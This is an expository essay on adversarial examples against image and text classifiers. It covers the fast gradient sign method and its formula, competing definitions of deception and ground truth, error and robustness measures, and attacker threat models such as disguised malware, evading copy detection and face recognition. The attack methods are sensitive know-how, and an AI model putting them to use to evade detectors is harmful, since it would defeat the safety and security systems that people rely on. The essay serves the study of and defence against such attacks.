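# Adversarial examples as deception: how they are defined, who judges them, and the game between attacker and classifier

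## What is an adversarial example, and in what sense is it a deception?

An adversarial example is an input made to cause a classifier to err. A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input it receives. It can be a spam filter that sorts mail into wanted and unwanted, a neural network that names the main object in a photograph, or a customs officer who decides which suitcases to open. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks and images. This research grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that networks with excellent scores on ordinary pictures would mislabel the same pictures after changes that a person could hardly see. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces the practice back to work in 2004 on getting unwanted mail past spam filters.

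People often say that an adversarial example "fools" the classifier, and OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to optical illusions for machines. Whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on how the term "adversarial example" is defined.

### The panda and the gibbon

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. We call the list x and the classifier f, so f(x) is the label the classifier gives the picture. A neural network computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one. The probability of that label is the network's confidence. To train the network, its builders adjust its internal parameters θ step by step to reduce a loss function, J(θ, x, y), on a large set of labelled pictures. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability.

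An attacker can use the same function in the other direction, holding θ fixed and adjusting the picture so that the loss rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows how. It is a list with one entry for each number in x, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each entry and took a single step:

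η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), and then x' = x + η

Each number in the picture goes up by ε where an increase raises the loss, and down by ε where a decrease does. The list of changes, η, is the perturbation. A norm measures its size. The max norm, L∞, is the largest change to any single number, here exactly ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a limit on it would allow a large change to a few pixels if the rest did not change.

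In the field's best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after the step, "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the figure's caption as reproduced in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, adds that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used in the publication, so the printed panda and the printed "gibbon" are identical.

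The formula pushes the picture away from its correct label but doesn't control which wrong label the classifier outputs. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label follows a different gradient. In OpenAI's example, the attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, finds the direction that increases the probability of "cat", and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so small a change can have such a large effect by using a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Adding η to the picture changes the total by the sum of each weight times its pixel's change. If each pixel changes by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the total rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The handwritten digits in the MNIST collection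 have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so when ε is 0.25 the total rises by 196m. If the signs are random instead, the expected change in the total is zero, and for weights of equal size the typical change is εm√n, or 7m. The crafted change therefore moves the total 28 times as far, although no single pixel changes by more, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

The arithmetic holds up in practice. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99% after the step, though people could still read the images easily. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their builders make them nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. As evidence, they showed that the same quick step also worked on deeper networks, one of which mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits.

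### How the meaning of the term moved

In 2013 the term "adversarial example" had a narrow meaning. Szegedy and colleagues took a picture x, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier f gave f(x + r) = l and every pixel stayed within its permitted range. They called the resulting pictures adversarial examples. In their best-known figure, the classifier labels altered pictures of a bus and other things as an ostrich. Each adversarial example was very close to a genuine input, was produced by a deliberate search, and received the chosen wrong label.

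In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls that he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write that paper, and says he feels "somewhat within my rights to push a definition". His definition comes from the OpenAI post, which he wrote in 2017 with five co-authors. It covers any input to a learned model that an attacker "intentionally designed" to make the model err. Of the three bundled features, it keeps only the deliberate search. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". Nobody had perturbed anything, but he counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he had looked for a strange setting that would make the model fail.

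There were reasons to broaden the definition besides the inventor's preference. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted the 2017 wording because it treats adversarial examples as a security problem, and real attackers often don't need to keep their changes to an input small. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) objected to the narrow definition on logical grounds. If adversarial changes had to be imperceptible, nobody could make an adversarial example for a human, because changing how a person classifies a picture already changes what the person perceives.

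The American standards institute, NIST (2025), still uses the narrow meaning, describing adversarial examples as modified samples that are similar to the original and change the model's prediction. Goodfellow concedes that the community has no standard definition, and none seems to have emerged since 2018.

### Three conditions for a deception

Suppose that an attacker submits an input x'. Write g for the ground truth, the standard of correctness, so that g(x') is the right label. It is reasonable to say that the attacker has deceived the classifier when

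1. the classifier errs: f(x') differs from g(x');
2. a trusted judge, usually a person, would have given the right answer;
3. someone made x' for the purpose of causing the error.

Because an adversarial example must cause an error, a change that alters both the true class and the classifier's label does not count. If an attacker adds ink to a 3 until it is an 8, and the classifier outputs "8", the classifier is correct. The requirement also excludes copying a model by querying it, which causes no mistake. Corrupting the training data does cause mistakes, but it does so by changing f itself. With an adversarial example, f stays fixed and the attacker controls only its input.

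Requiring a trusted judge excludes inputs on which nobody could be expected to do better. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that they were hardly readable, and their network still labelled 51% of them correctly. The other 49% count as errors because the experimenters knew the original digits. But it would be odd to say the network was deceived when a person could barely read the digits either, since deception implies that the truth was available. In many experiments the judge also supplies the ground truth, so the first two conditions become parts of a single comparison. Whether human judgement should supply the ground truth is disputed. Goodfellow, and Elsayed and colleagues, both define a mistake as a departure from correct behaviour and treat human labels as an approximation to it. The apple example gives one reason to hesitate, because Goodfellow's family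 could tell that the object was fruit, but "apple" was only their best guess.

If the definition did not require a purpose, it would include every input that a classifier gets wrong and a person would get right, even ordinary errors. The networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on half of the MNIST digits mislabelled about 2% of unaltered test images. Errors caused by random noise are ordinary too. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, about the size of the crafted perturbations, left the error rate between 2.2% and 2.6%, while the crafted perturbations raised it to 100% on the network they were made for. So purpose makes a measurable difference, at least when the attacker works by small changes, because the attacker searches for a direction that causes errors and random noise almost never points that way. Goodfellow accordingly calls such inputs very unlikely to occur naturally.

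The apple photograph has no such trace. If a shopper had taken the same photograph for some innocent reason, the pixels and the wrong tag would have been identical, but on the 2017 definition it would have been an ordinary error. Gilmer and colleagues openly accept this consequence. On their account, the input need not be special in itself, as long as an adversary supplied it. The classifier computes the same thing either way, but the distinction is justified because an error rate is less informative when someone is trying to cause errors. A network that errs on 1% of ordinary pictures will err about once in a hundred pictures if they arrive by chance. An attacker, as Goodfellow points out, can search for a single input that causes a mistake and then send it every time. The network's owner can learn almost nothing about that case from the 1% figure.

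For the same reason, "made" should probably be read broadly. An attacker who searches ordinary photographs and submits one that the network misclassifies has not literally designed the image, but has chosen it for its effect, much as Goodfellow did with the fruit.

None of the three conditions concerns what happens inside the classifier. A person who is deceived ends up believing something false, but here a false output is enough, whether or not the system has anything that could be called a belief. This minimal sense of deception is useful because it covers a network, a hand-written rule and a person fooled by camouflage, all of which Gilmer and colleagues mention as possible victims. The conditions also don't require the deception to be hidden from onlookers. The panda example is striking partly because a human bystander notices nothing while the network outputs the wrong animal, but only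 the wrong output counts as deceiving the classifier.

### Does a failed attempt count?

The literature is divided over whether an input made to cause a mistake still counts as an adversarial example if it fails to cause one. Goodfellow says it does, because researchers want to report an error rate on adversarial examples, and that rate would be 100% by definition if only the successful ones counted. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest between attack and defence methods, also applies the term to any example that an adversary has modified intending to cause a misclassification, and notes that a model may still classify it correctly.

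Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know about the systems they attack, take the opposite view that the input must have been crafted "to successfully trigger" an incorrect answer. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of defences, avoids this disagreement by defining a successful attack as one in which the classifier outputs a label the attacker wants and the distance between x' and x stays within a limit.

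| Source | Must the input be close to a genuine one? | Must it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Yes, imperceptibly | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | No, on Goodfellow's reading |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* | It must be a modified example; the definition sets no limit | No |
| Fenaux and Kerschbaum | No | Yes |
| NIST | Yes | Yes |

Counting every attempt as an adversarial example, whether or not it succeeds, lets researchers compare classifiers under the same attack. Goodfellow and colleagues counted this way when they trained a network on inputs altered by their one-step method, a defence now known as adversarial training. The network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The second figure makes sense only if the 82.1% that the network labelled correctly also count as adversarial examples. The paper's abstract describes adversarial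 examples as inputs that do produce an incorrect answer, so its definition and its statistics do not quite agree. Such an error rate depends as much on the attacker's skill as on the classifier. Clumsy attempts lower it, and a better attack on the same network may raise it again. Goodfellow likewise describes accuracy under attack as usually an upper bound.

Requiring an adversarial example to succeed suits a different question, whether a misleading input exists near a given picture and how far away the nearest one is. When Szegedy and colleagues tested each network on adversarial examples made for it, the error rate was always 100%, as Goodfellow's argument predicts, so the informative number was the distortion required. It took an average distortion of 0.062 to make one linear classifier mislabel every training image. It took 0.14 for a version trained with a strong penalty on large weights,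 though that version also mislabelled 20% of clean test images, compared with 7.4% for the first. Guarantees also depend on this definition, because a proof can show that every attempt within a certain distance of a picture will fail, but it cannot prevent people from making attempts.

If an adversarial example must fool the classifier, the same image can qualify for one classifier but not for another. Szegedy and colleagues altered a batch of digit images so that one network misclassified all of them, then tested the batch on a second network of the same design, trained on different images. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them. Under the stricter definition, most of the batch were therefore not adversarial examples for the second network, only slightly noisy digits.

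The two usages can be reconciled if "adversarial example" names the attempt and "deception" names the result. In ordinary English, a liar whom nobody believes has tried to deceive but has not deceived anyone. An adversarial example then requires an attacker who intends to deceive, and it becomes a deception of a particular classifier when that classifier makes an error that the trusted judge would not.

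## Whose judgement decides what the right answer is?

An attacker deceives a classifier only if the label f(x') differs from the right one, g(x'), so every claim of deception depends on where g comes from. In an ordinary test set, somebody has already labelled each picture, but nobody has labelled an attacker's new picture. The right label could be the one people would give the picture, or the one that is actually true of it.

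### Human judgement or correctness

In *MagNet*, which proposes a defence that screens and repairs inputs before a classifier labels them, Meng and Chen (2017) define the right answer as "human's prevailing judgment". This judgment, g, assigns each input one of the task's classes, or an extra label if the input is unlikely to belong to the task. An adversarial example is an input that does not occur naturally in the task and on which the classifier, f, disagrees with g. By their definition, a perfect classifier matches human decisions, and Meng and Chen conclude that any other classifier is bound to have adversarial examples.

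The textbook by Petersen and Zech (2025), *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, also interprets g as the way a human would classify the input, but ties it to data. Take a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which the same picture may turn up with either label y. Wherever the task's data can occur, g(x) must be the more probable label:

P[y = g(x) | x] ≥ P[y = −g(x) | x]

Petersen and Zech rely on people to label the remaining inputs. The process that generates the task's pictures would not produce a photograph of a panda with crafted noise added, so the data don't determine its label. A person would still call it a panda, so that is the value of g.

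A construction in the same book shows how much can depend on these unlabelled inputs. In a version with numbers, each input has two coordinates, but the second is zero in all of the task's data. The right answer is the sign of the first. A classifier computes a score, 0.1 times the first coordinate plus 0.9 times the second, and outputs the score's sign, which is correct on every input the task can produce. At the point (1, 0) the score is 0.1. If an attacker changes the second coordinate to −0.12, the score becomes −0.008 and the label flips. No amount of ordinary data could show that this is a mistake. It is a mistake only if the right answer still depends on the first coordinate alone when the second is not zero, and somebody has to decide whether it does.

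Goodfellow, like Elsayed and colleagues, treats human labels as only an approximation to the truth, though perhaps the best available in vision. They would say that human judgement can itself be wrong. Goodfellow points out that people fall for optical illusions and are not very good at some of the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One of its 1,000 classes is the dhole, an Asian wild dog. If the majority's answer defined the truth and most people said "fox", a network that correctly output "dhole" would count as wrong. Goodfellow would also like machines to be harder to fool than people. This aim is hard even to state under Meng and Chen's definition, because a classifier that improved on human judgement for some artificial input would count as mistaken on that input.

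A defender of human judgement can fairly reply that the relevant people are those who know the subject, such as zoologists, who can recognise a dhole. But then "prevailing" judgement depends on whom one asks and how fine the labels are. Elsayed and colleagues faced this problem when choosing pictures for their experiment on human viewers. ImageNet has classes such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" that typical people may not be able to identify, so they merged some of the fine classes into six familiar ones: dog, cat, broccoli, cabbage, spider and snake. Almost anyone can judge whether a picture shows a dog, but most people might not name the breed given in the dataset.

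### Can anyone deceive people if people set the standard?

Elsayed and colleagues also object to the human standard on logical grounds. If an adversarial example were an input on which the classifier's output differs from human output, nobody could make one for a human. If the classifier f is a person and the standard g is whatever that person says, then f(x) = g(x) for every input, so the person can never be wrong.

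The argument works only if the victim and the judge give the same output, but their outputs can differ. Suppose ten people look at an altered picture of a cat for as long as they like and all say "cat". An eleventh person sees it for a fraction of a second and says "dog". This answer deviates from the prevailing human judgement, so the picture is an adversarial example under Meng and Chen's definition, without any appeal to a truth beyond what people say. The victim and the judge could also be the same person, who judges the picture again after more time with it.

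Elsayed and colleagues rely on the judgement of a person with no time limit. They showed people altered pictures very briefly, and kept the alterations small enough that such a person would generally still give the original class. They therefore say that they fooled the hurried viewers, rather than replacing a picture of one thing with a picture of another.

So their objection rules out deceiving the judge, though not deceiving a person. If a picture misled everybody, however long they looked, the prevailing judgement would be the misled one, and g would agree with it. Elsayed and colleagues accept the practical side of this, saying that future work that aims to fool people without a time limit will need a better ground truth than visual labelling by humans.

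Some pictures have a right answer that doesn't depend on viewers' judgement. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) mentions "the dress", a 2015 photograph, as a possible case of human susceptibility. Some viewers saw a white and gold dress and others a blue and black one, and looking longer did not settle the disagreement. The dress itself was blue and black. A vote among viewers might have produced either answer, but it would not have determined which was right. We can say that one person is deceived by comparing that person with others, but to say that people in general are deceived, we need some check other than looking.

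### When the answer can be checked

Arithmetic is the clearest case where human judgement doesn't decide the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues use the example of predicting whether a number is prime, which people in a hurry are probably not very good at. Many would guess that 91 is prime, but it is 7 × 13. Even if most people said it was prime, a model that agreed with them would be wrong. People are not even the best approximation to the right answer here, since a computer can do the division.

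The right answer is nearly as clear in malware detection. Henderson and colleagues describe an attacker who disguises a program, already known to be malicious, so that a detector labels it safe. The disguised program is still malware, so the right answer is known in advance. Goodfellow similarly suggests that the interesting changes for this task are transformations of code that preserve its function. One can run the program on an isolated machine to see whether it still does damage. People have to decide which behaviour counts as malicious, but they can do so before the attack instead of judging each input separately. If the disguise breaks the program so that it does no harm, a detector that labels it safe may well be right.

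Correctness is harder to define for pictures. Elsayed and colleagues note that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and that it is philosophically difficult to define the real object class of an image that is not a picture of a real object. If there is no real class, a human label can hardly approximate it. A lightly altered photograph of a panda can still be labelled by what stood in front of the camera, but an image that a program generated from scratch has no such history. Henderson and colleagues add that image datasets take their labels from what people perceive, not from a verified truth. For generated images, then, an absolute standard seems to add little to the considered judgement of careful observers.

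Careful observers may still disagree about the right answer. Text gives the clearest examples, because one word can matter a lot. Henderson and colleagues tested an attack on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One review said that a film ranked among an actor's "best screen work". The attack added two words, "cram" and "cheesy", and the network's probability for "positive" fell from 1.00 to 0.34, which changed the label to negative. But "cheesy" is a criticism, and Henderson and colleagues think it less likely that the network is making a mistake here. They also cite a survey by Jia and Liang in which people sometimes changed their own answers to reading comprehension questions when the passages were altered.

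If 55 readers in 100 call such a review positive and 45 call it negative, Petersen and Zech's rule makes "positive" the right answer. (They assume there are no exact ties.) A classifier that outputs "negative" is then wrong, even though 45 readers agree with it. Adding one word might reverse the split, and g would flip although only ten readers had changed their minds. Forcing people to choose a class conceals how unsure they are. Elsayed and colleagues gave their viewers only two buttons, but Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) remark in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the pictures were confusing enough to make "I do not know" a plausible answer.

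Henderson and colleagues try to avoid relying on anyone's judgement of the right answer. They divide the change in the classifier's output by the change in its input, call this ratio the adversarial gain, and compare it with the gain between pairs of ordinary inputs. In one version, the input distance is the number of changed words, and the output distance is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. The average gain was 0.018 for ordinary pairs of reviews and 0.241 for attacked reviews, about thirteen times as high. This shows that the classifier's output is unusually sensitive to the attack but, as they acknowledge, not that the output is wrong. Deleting "not" from "not guilty", for example, ought to change the output completely.

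### Three ways to count an error

People who agree about g can still disagree about whether to use g(x), the right answer for the attacker's starting input x, or g(x'), the right answer for the input x' that the attacker submits. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the label f(x') with.

| Definition | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|
| Error region | f(x') ≠ g(x'): the label is wrong for the submitted input |
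| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x): the label differs from the one the classifier gave before |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ g(x): the label is wrong for the original input |

Under each definition, the classifier's risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one successful x' within the attacker's budget. Its robustness is the average distance from x to the nearest successful x'.

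The three definitions are equivalent under two assumptions. The classifier must label the original correctly, so that f(x) = g(x), and the right answer must stay the same for every x' the attacker can reach, so that g(x') = g(x). Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption truth proximity. Both hold for the panda image that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" after it was altered. With the corrupted-instance definition, truth proximity alone ensures that a successful x' is misclassified.

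When truth proximity fails, the definitions can disagree even about a perfect classifier. Suppose the input is a single number x, the right answer is class 1 when x is at least 0 and class 0 otherwise, and the classifier follows this rule exactly. An attacker moves x = 0.1 to x' = −0.05. The classifier now outputs 0, which is the right answer for −0.05, so there is no error under the error-region definition. But the attack succeeds under the prediction-change definition, because the classifier output 1 before the move. It also succeeds under the corrupted-instance definition, because the new output differs from the right answer for the original input, which was 1.

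We can calculate a set of risks for the same example if the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the attacker may move each by up to 0.15. The table compares the perfect classifier with one whose threshold is 0.1 and one that always outputs 1.

| Classifier | Errors without an attack | Error-region risk | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 (perfect) | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
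| Threshold at 0.1 | 5% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Always outputs 1 | 50% | 57.5% | 0% | 50% |

Only the error-region risk differs between the perfect classifier and the one with the misplaced threshold. The classifier that ignores its input is the best of the three by prediction change because its output never changes, even though half of its answers are wrong.

Diochnos and colleagues prove that prediction-change robustness can be much larger than error-region robustness in a standard learning problem. An input is a string of bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is 1 when certain bits are all 1. Suppose five bits matter, but a learning algorithm has produced a classifier that outputs 1 only when those five and 95 others are all 1. In a random input, about fifty of these hundred bits are 0, so an attacker must flip about fifty bits to change the classifier's output,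 and its prediction-change robustness is 50. But only two or three of the five important bits are likely to be 0. An attacker who flips those makes the right answer 1, while the classifier almost certainly still outputs 0. By Diochnos and colleagues' bound, the error-region robustness is at most 6. The classifier seems robust under the first measure because its output rarely changes, even when it should. Find-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces rules with this kind of unnecessary condition for many targets.

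A published attack can also meet its attackers' criterion without causing an error. Henderson and colleagues discuss one that aimed to make a translation system include the words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") in its German output. The original English sentence was about a toddler cooking with another person. The attack replaced "toddler" with "dog" and "cooking" with "sit". The German words appeared, but the system had translated the new sentence correctly.

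One remedy is to require that f(x') be wrong for both the original and the submitted input. Diochnos and colleagues attribute this stricter definition to *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), by Suggala and colleagues. Petersen and Zech reach a similar result by requiring that x and x' have the same true class and that the classifier be right about x. Under either definition, the move from 0.1 to −0.05 does not produce an adversarial example. But both also exclude the attack on the hundred-bit rule, which the error-region definition includes. In that attack, the right answer changes but the classifier's output does not. The classifier is therefore wrong about the submitted input, and if a trusted judge would have noticed the change, there seems no reason to deny that the attacker has deceived the classifier.

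### Why experimenters keep the original label

The error-region definition is hard to use because someone has to know g(x') for every input x' an attacker might submit. Goodfellow points out that asking people to label all the attack images is slow and expensive. Experimenters therefore usually give x' the same label as x and keep the perturbation small in the hope that the label is still correct.

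As a result, the two camps measure much the same thing. Elsayed and colleagues count an altered image as misclassified if the output differs from the human label of the clean image. Meng and Chen define an adversarial example by the human judgement of x' itself, but they describe the attacks in their tests as maximising the loss for the original's label or driving the output away from it. Both sets of experiments therefore count corrupted-instance errors against human labels. Diochnos and colleagues don't object to this as an approximation when g(x') is unavailable, only to using it as the definition.

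In theoretical work it often is the definition. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) sets out the risk of a classifier that labels a set A of inputs +1 and all others, Aᶜ, as the second class:

R(A) = ∫ S(1 on Aᶜ) dP₁ + ∫ S(1 on A) dP₀

P₁ and P₀ are the input distributions of the two classes. S takes the worst case within distance ε, so S(1 on Aᶜ) equals 1 at every point from which a move of at most ε can reach Aᶜ. The first integral adds up the +1 points that an attacker can push out of A, and the second adds up the points of the other class that an attacker can push into A. Each point keeps its original label wherever it lands, so the formula gives the corrupted-instance risk, which is 15% for the perfect classifier in the example above.

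*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* examines the effect of training a classifier to make such a risk small. Suggala and colleagues observe that the older definition tacitly assumes that the right answer stays the same near each point. They compare the result of training with a Bayes-optimal classifier, which always outputs the most probable label and so makes as few errors as possible on ordinary data. Training against the older risk still yields a Bayes-optimal classifier if a Bayes-optimal classifier satisfies a margin condition (roughly, that ordinary inputs lie away from its boundary), but it may not otherwise.

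A lopsided version of the number example shows how this can happen. Let three quarters of the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining quarter between −1 and 0. The perfect classifier still has a corrupted-instance risk of 15%. If the threshold is moved down to −0.15, no attacker can push an input from the larger class across it, and the risk falls to 7.5%. But the classifier then mislabels 3.75% of the inputs even when nobody is attacking. Training that minimised only this risk would produce the less accurate classifier.

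Suggala and colleagues' training objective adds ordinary error to a penalty, weighted by λ, for errors under attack. A base classifier supplies the answers that the penalty treats as right. If that classifier is not Bayes-optimal, the two terms favour different classifiers, and the result stays close to the most accurate one only when λ is small. Training a network to keep agreeing with human judgement under attack can therefore reduce its accuracy if people are not the most accurate judges.

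Whether the shifted threshold is a fault depends on whether the label describes the original input or the altered one. If x is a patient's temperature, measured from the point at which fever begins, and someone changes the reading from 0.1 to −0.05, the patient still has a fever. The right label is the one for the original number, so a classifier that leans towards "fever" may be doing its job well. If x is instead the balance of a bank account and the attacker actually withdraws the money, the account is overdrawn, and "overdrawn" is the right label. Editing a malicious program is like the bank case, because the edited program is the one that will run. In the fever case someone has been misled about the patient, but a doctor who saw only the false reading would have made the same error as the classifier.

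## How close must the input be to a genuine one?

Experimenters who reuse the original label for an altered picture assume the alteration is too small to change the right answer. Gilmer and colleagues call this "label propagation", and it lets a program make and score thousands of attacks without a person judging the pictures. They say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

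Many papers on defences also assume that a real attacker has to escape notice, so the change must be hard to see. This calls for a different limit from preserving the label, because an obvious change can still leave the panda plainly a panda. In practice, researchers have mostly used one numerical limit for both purposes.

### Measuring the change

An attacker's budget usually limits one of three norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that change.

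*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) explains that such norms stand in for human perception. A search for an adversarial example may need thousands of comparisons between pictures, which a computer can make in moments but would take a person far longer.

The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each photograph has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit on the change is an L∞ norm of 8/255, which means that no number may change by more than about 0.031. If an attacker changes every number by that much, the L2 norm of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The table compares this with other changes.

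| Change to the picture | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Shift by one pixel a picture whose left half is dark (0.2) and right half light (0.8) | 32 | 5.88 | 0.6 |
| Shift by one pixel a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide | 1,024 | 55.4 | 1 |

A faint brightening of the whole picture has the same L2 norm as turning a single black pixel white. The half-dark picture would look the same to almost anyone after the shift, yet the L∞ norm of the change is 19 times the usual budget. The striped picture also looks the same after the shift, but its L2 distance from the original is the largest possible for any picture. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a one-pixel shift is subtle to people but large in any Lp norm for most images.

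Budgets in the other norms would exclude these shifts too. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended networks, has a CIFAR-10 contest with an L2 limit of 0.5. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lets the attacker change 20 pixels, about 2% of the picture, when the network has been adversarially trained. Each norm permits changes that another forbids, and a network that resists attacks in one norm may do much worse in another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten networks when the attacker may use whichever of several norms is worst for the network.

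### What real attackers are free to submit

Gilmer and colleagues sorted the inputs an attacker may submit into five kinds and looked for a real system that fitted each.

| Permitted input | What the attacker may submit | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no person could detect the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Pirated pay-per-view broadcasts |
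| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Disguises against face recognition, with guards present |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

To stream a boxing match without being caught by a program that looks for copies of the broadcast, pirates crop the picture, put a large background around it or film a television screen. Viewers notice these changes but don't mind, because they can still watch the fight. Spammers have more freedom because they have no original message to stay close to. Some put their advertisement in an image that they compose from scratch so that filters will miss it.

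In the face recognition case, a building's cameras scan for the faces of a banned group, and the group needs to get any one of its members inside. Guards at the door don't know the banned faces, but they watch for odd behaviour and make sure visitors' faces are visible. Any member may therefore try, in any disguise that passes for a real and mostly uncovered face. If nobody guards the door, the members may wear whatever they like, and the attack on the same classifier is unconstrained.

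Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case where an attack had to be indistinguishable from a genuine input. They grant that a less visible attack is often better, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change will make a visible one, or start from a different input. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small Lp budget.

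The attacks described in those papers seem less practical than simpler ones. The most common example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Another example was a number plate with an adversarial pattern that a speed camera would misread. A misreading would only lead to a human review, so a driver would do better with a clear spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs.

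An attacker can even submit unperturbed inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier, because it lowers accuracy on unperturbed pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unperturbed pictures by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget.

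Goodfellow, one of the five authors, dissents in a separate passage of the same paper. His colleagues suggest that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack, but he argues that volume rarely matters. The one-step attack that uses the sign of the gradient produces inputs from a set with zero volume, yet most undefended networks misclassify nearly all of them, and an attacker can find them predictably. He would weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers will be present. In one comparison he cites, a network with a certain defence was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defends the study of small perturbations as basic research, which may show how networks work whether or not criminals would use them.

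*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum commentary on the paper, offers a less flattering guess, that researchers kept to small perturbations because they are fun and easy. One short equation defines them, and studying them requires no knowledge of what the pictures show. That ease is also the legitimate reason for the limit. The lack of real cases counts heavily against small perturbations as a model of what criminals do, but not as a way of keeping the label. Their value for that purpose depends on whether small changes do keep the label and on how many other label-keeping changes the limit excludes.

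### Harmless changes outside the limit

The limit excludes many adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, which was then the best defence on MNIST's handwritten digits for an L∞ budget of 0.3. No one had broken it within that budget. They ignored the budget and changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps away from a bright one. The digit stayed intact and easy to read, but the network labelled none of the altered images correctly. They also tried drawing a single line across the digit at a random angle. This attack used no knowledge of the network and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

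Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, changed only brightness. Their program uses a formula with about ten adjustable numbers to replace each shade of grey with another, so pixels that shared a shade still do. A white 7 on black might become a dark grey 7 on light grey. They adjusted the formula to make the classifier's errors as large as possible, with a penalty on extreme settings to protect the picture's quality. The Madry network's accuracy fell from 88.79% to 9.79%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Peng and colleagues claim that people can still read the digits, based on the preserved outlines and the look of the results. This seems true of the examples they print, but it would fail for any setting that made two shades nearly equal.

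A larger budget would not solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the background attack changes a picture so much that a budget large enough to include the result would also include pictures of other digits. A network that kept the same label for every picture within that budget would have to give some 3s and some 8s the same label.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

A classifier can also fail by keeping the same label when the label should change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance and tested it with no limit on the size of the change. They built a network that can run backwards. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the picture, but only some of them, the class scores, determine the label. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers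 from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was about as accurate as common designs of the time, and a gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary network.

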